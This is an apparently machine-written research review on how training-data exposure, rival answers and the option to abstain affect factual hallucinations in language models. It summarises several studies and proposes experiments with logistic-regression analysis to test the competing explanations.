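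They would also count the documents that link each subject to the strongest rival answer, for example the city other than Honolulu that appears most often with Obama. They should choose this rival from the text before running the model, because using the model's own wrong answer would make the measurement circular again.

Researchers could measure whether a model has stored a fact by using the encoding test's unfinished passages, which differ from the questions used to count errors. They should add similar passages about events after the model's training ended, to measure how often the model can infer the answer from the context alone.

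Next, the researchers would ask ordinary questions about the facts, and about some fictional entities, in several wordings. The model would answer every question twice, once when told always to guess and once when allowed to decline. The researchers would record whether each answer was right, wrong or an abstention, judging the whole answer rather than just its first token.

They could then analyse the answers with logistic regression, a method for estimating how several factors change the odds of an outcome. The odds of an error are its probability divided by the probability of no error. One suitable formula is:

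log(odds of an error) = a + b₁ log(F + 1) + b₂ log(R + 1) + b₃G + entity effect + relation effect

F is the number of documents for the fact, R is the number for its rival, and G measures how easy the answer is to guess. Adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The entity effect lets the researchers compare facts about the same person, such as Obama's birthplace and the names of his primary-school teachers, and the relation effect lets them compare questions of the same kind.

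Suppose that, with natural logarithms, b₁ is −0.3. Ten times as many documents about a fact would then roughly halve the odds of an error. If b₂ is 0.3, ten times as many documents about the rival would roughly double those odds. Increasing both counts tenfold would leave the odds unchanged, so only the ratio of the two counts would matter. If b₂ is close to zero, only the number of documents about the fact itself would matter.

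Storage should be added to the formula only in a second analysis. Exposure affects storage, so including storage from the start could hide a real effect of exposure. If b₁ drops to about zero when storage is added, exposure probably reduces errors by helping the model store facts. If b₁ hardly changes, exposure may also help recall, although a poor measure of storage would produce the same result.

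The researchers would run the analysis separately for answers where the model had to guess and answers where it could decline. If b₁ is clearly negative when the model must guess but close to zero when it may decline, low exposure makes the model less accurate without making it say more false things.

Counting can't rule out every hidden difference between common and rare facts, so the last step is an experiment. Researchers would invent facts, decide at random how many times each fact and its rival appear in the training data, and train models on them. Some facts should be common but have rivals that are far more common. The researchers should also train otherwise identical models, some to guess when unsure and others to decline. The fact-injection experiments by Wang and colleagues and the exposure experiment in *When the Wrong Key Wins* cover parts of this design, but neither varied how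 often both the fact and its rival appeared, and neither let the models decline.

### Training on invented biographies

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment on exposure in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025). They trained small models, usually with 44 million parameters, on biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each biography contained six randomly chosen details, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer, so no detail gave a clue to another. They wrote 25 sentence templates for each kind of detail. For each person, they used 20 in training and kept five for testing, so the model could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

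In one run with 128,000 people, 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as the others. From the published settings, that is about 90 biographies for each celebrity and 11 for each of the others. The model learned the celebrities' details but got only about half of the other people's right. Further training on those other people raised its accuracy on them to nearly 70%. This is good evidence that exposure itself affects accuracy, because the celebrities differed from the others only in how often they appeared. Guessing can't explain much of the result, since every detail had at least 100 possible values.

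The researchers also tested a model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. A model that has no information about someone should spread its probability across all the possible answers. With 100 equally likely university majors, for example, its average surprisal for the correct one would be 6.6 bits. If it gave 90% of its probability to one major at random, the average would rise to 9.9 bits, because it would usually pick a wrong major and leave little probability for the correct one. Zucchet and colleagues used this kind of comparison to detect overconfidence.

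Early in training, the model performed about as well on people it had never read about as a model with no information about them should. But it became overconfident about them as it began to learn facts about other people. This suggests that a lack of information isn't enough to cause confident errors, because the model lacked information about the people it had never read about throughout training. Learning to give details for familiar names seems to have led it to give them for unfamiliar names too.

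The model was still less confident about unfamiliar people than about familiar ones. It could have used that signal to abstain, but the experiment didn't allow abstaining. The experiment therefore supports the rate reading when "information" means exposure, but can't show whether low exposure would still cause false statements in a model that could abstain.

### Recognising a fact before producing it

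Results from He and colleagues show that a count of shared documents isn't enough to predict whether a model will recognise a fact. They asked OLMo2-32B whether pairs of people were married, putting each name first in turn. In some pairs, one person's name appeared at least 100,000 times in Dolma and the other's no more than 1,000 times. The model recognised 71% of these marriages when the more common name came first and 45% when the rarer name did. When both names were common, it recognised 67% in either order.

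The number of documents that mention both people is the same whichever name comes first. A defender of the exposure view could reply that texts usually state such a marriage from the famous person's side, so the model has read one version of the fact more often than the other. This is similar to a suggestion by He and colleagues, who counted each name separately but did not count either version. They also asked only yes-or-no questions about true marriages. A model that said "yes" more readily when the first name was famous would produce the same pattern. The design above would need to include false marriages to rule this out.

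Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, did include false statements. They fine-tuned eight open models, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten paraphrases of each of 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. All the models learned to judge whether an answer was correct before they learned to produce the correct answer.

This supports the idea that storage comes in degrees. Telling a correct answer from one wrong alternative requires 1 bit of information, while picking a city from 800 equally likely ones requires about 9.6 bits. A model trained on a fact a few times could easily have enough information for the first task but not the second.

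Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models. They asked about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, assuming that more text covers stock prices than basketball scores and that little covers lottery numbers. For older events, the models often could neither judge nor produce the answers. As the events became more recent, the models could first judge the answers and then also produce them. These changes came at the earliest dates for stock prices, and the models never fully reached the stage of producing lottery numbers. Davidson and colleagues did not count the documents on each topic, so this is weaker evidence about exposure than the experiment with invented facts.

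### Experiments with rivals

Davidson and colleagues also changed the answers to facts the models had already learned, and trained them only on the new answers. The models began to give the new answer and almost never gave the old one, but they still judged both correct. The new answers seem to have crowded out the old ones, but the old ones might have disappeared even without a rival. In a separate experiment, training on unrelated facts also made the models much worse at producing what they had learned, while their ability to judge it lasted better. A fair test would compare equal amounts of further training on rival facts and unrelated ones.

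Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) give clearer evidence in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* that the relative frequency of two names can cause errors. They trained models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text and a small amount of invented data, then asked them questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The models first tended to choose the country that had appeared more often in their training text, which would be France. Later they favoured whichever country came first or last in the question. With enough training examples, they learned to choose the larger one.

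When Chan and colleagues changed the training text so that all countries appeared about equally often, the early preference for common names became much weaker, and the models learned the correct method sooner. Models trained on ordinary frequencies never lost the preference completely, and even late in training they were more accurate when the right answer was the more common name. The same stages appeared in the same order in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, although not every stage appeared in every model and task.

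These results make it less likely that only the right answer's exposure matters. But the researchers counted how often countries appeared, not how often texts stated their areas, and they considered only the two countries in the question as possible answers. A raw correlation could also be misleading, because countries that appear more often in the text tend to be larger (the logarithms of count and area have a correlation of 0.62). A model that always chose the more common name would therefore often be right without knowing either country's area.

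Elazar and colleagues estimated the effect of rival answers without training models on altered data. They applied their correction to 32 older models and found that the objects appearing most often with a subject significantly influenced what the models predicted. Chicago, for example, might influence predictions about Obama. This method takes much less computation than an experiment, but it depends on the researchers having identified every important factor that affects both the text and the answers.

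### Fictional entities and the option to decline

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) provides the best available data on the disagreement about declining to answer. Jung and Gonen created 62,411 names and terms, such as "London Runway International Auto Fashion Show", by recombining parts of real ones, and kept only those that never appeared in Dolma. They asked models about these and counted every response that wasn't an abstention as a hallucination.

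On the full set, the rate ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Gemma 3 12B. Neither model should have had any information about these concepts, so missing information can't explain the tenfold difference. Across the six models that answered the full set, the average rate was 16% when they were asked whether a concept existed and 33% when they were asked what it meant. Both results support the view that a lack of information leads to false statements only when something else makes the model answer.

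Some of the difference may reflect general caution, because Llama also declined relatively often to answer about real, common concepts. The test may also overcount hallucinations. One of its invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis", which a model could reasonably explain as a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole, even if the phrase doesn't appear in Dolma. The test can also miss errors in answers counted as abstentions. Jung and Gonen checked 64 of these by hand and found that 17% contained false information about something else.

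Models that declined to answer more often about fictional concepts also tended to decline more often about rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept, the correlation between these rates was 0.78, compared with 0.31 for fictional and common concepts. Researchers can therefore use fictional concepts in place of rare ones to measure how readily a model declines, but not how its errors change with exposure, because exposure to fictional concepts is always zero.

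### Results that would refute each view

The rarity view would be wrong if randomly varying how often a fact appears in the training data had no effect on errors about that fact. Zucchet and colleagues' results already make that outcome unlikely for small models. The stronger claim that rarity causes most hallucinations could still be false. Researchers could test it by taking a random sample of users' real questions and, for each wrong answer, counting the training documents that contain the relevant fact. If most of the errors concerned facts found in many documents, the stronger claim would be wrong.

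Researchers could try to refute the limited-memory view by taking a model that keeps getting certain facts wrong and training it longer on those facts without making it larger. If it learned them and got no worse at anything else, a lack of space couldn't have caused the errors. Improvement on those facts alone wouldn't refute the view, because the model might have made room for them by losing something the researchers didn't test.

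The retrieval view depends on the assumption that the encoding test measures storage. If models completed passages about events after their training as often as passages about earlier events, their success would come from clues in the text, and there would be little reason to think that they had stored the facts they failed to recall. The view would also be less plausible if hints corrected errors about facts the model had never read as often as errors about facts it had read.

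The claim that strong rivals make models get well-known facts wrong would itself be wrong if a model that had read a fact 1,000 times was just as accurate on it when the rival appeared 100,000 times as when it appeared ten times. If rivals reduced accuracy only on facts the model had rarely read, the conjecture would still hold in a modified form.

The view that models make false statements because they answer when they should decline would be wrong if models trained on the same facts made equally many false statements whether their later training rewarded guessing or declining. It would be weakened if models trained to decline still made more false statements about facts they had rarely read than about common ones, because having little information would then still cause errors despite the option to abstain.
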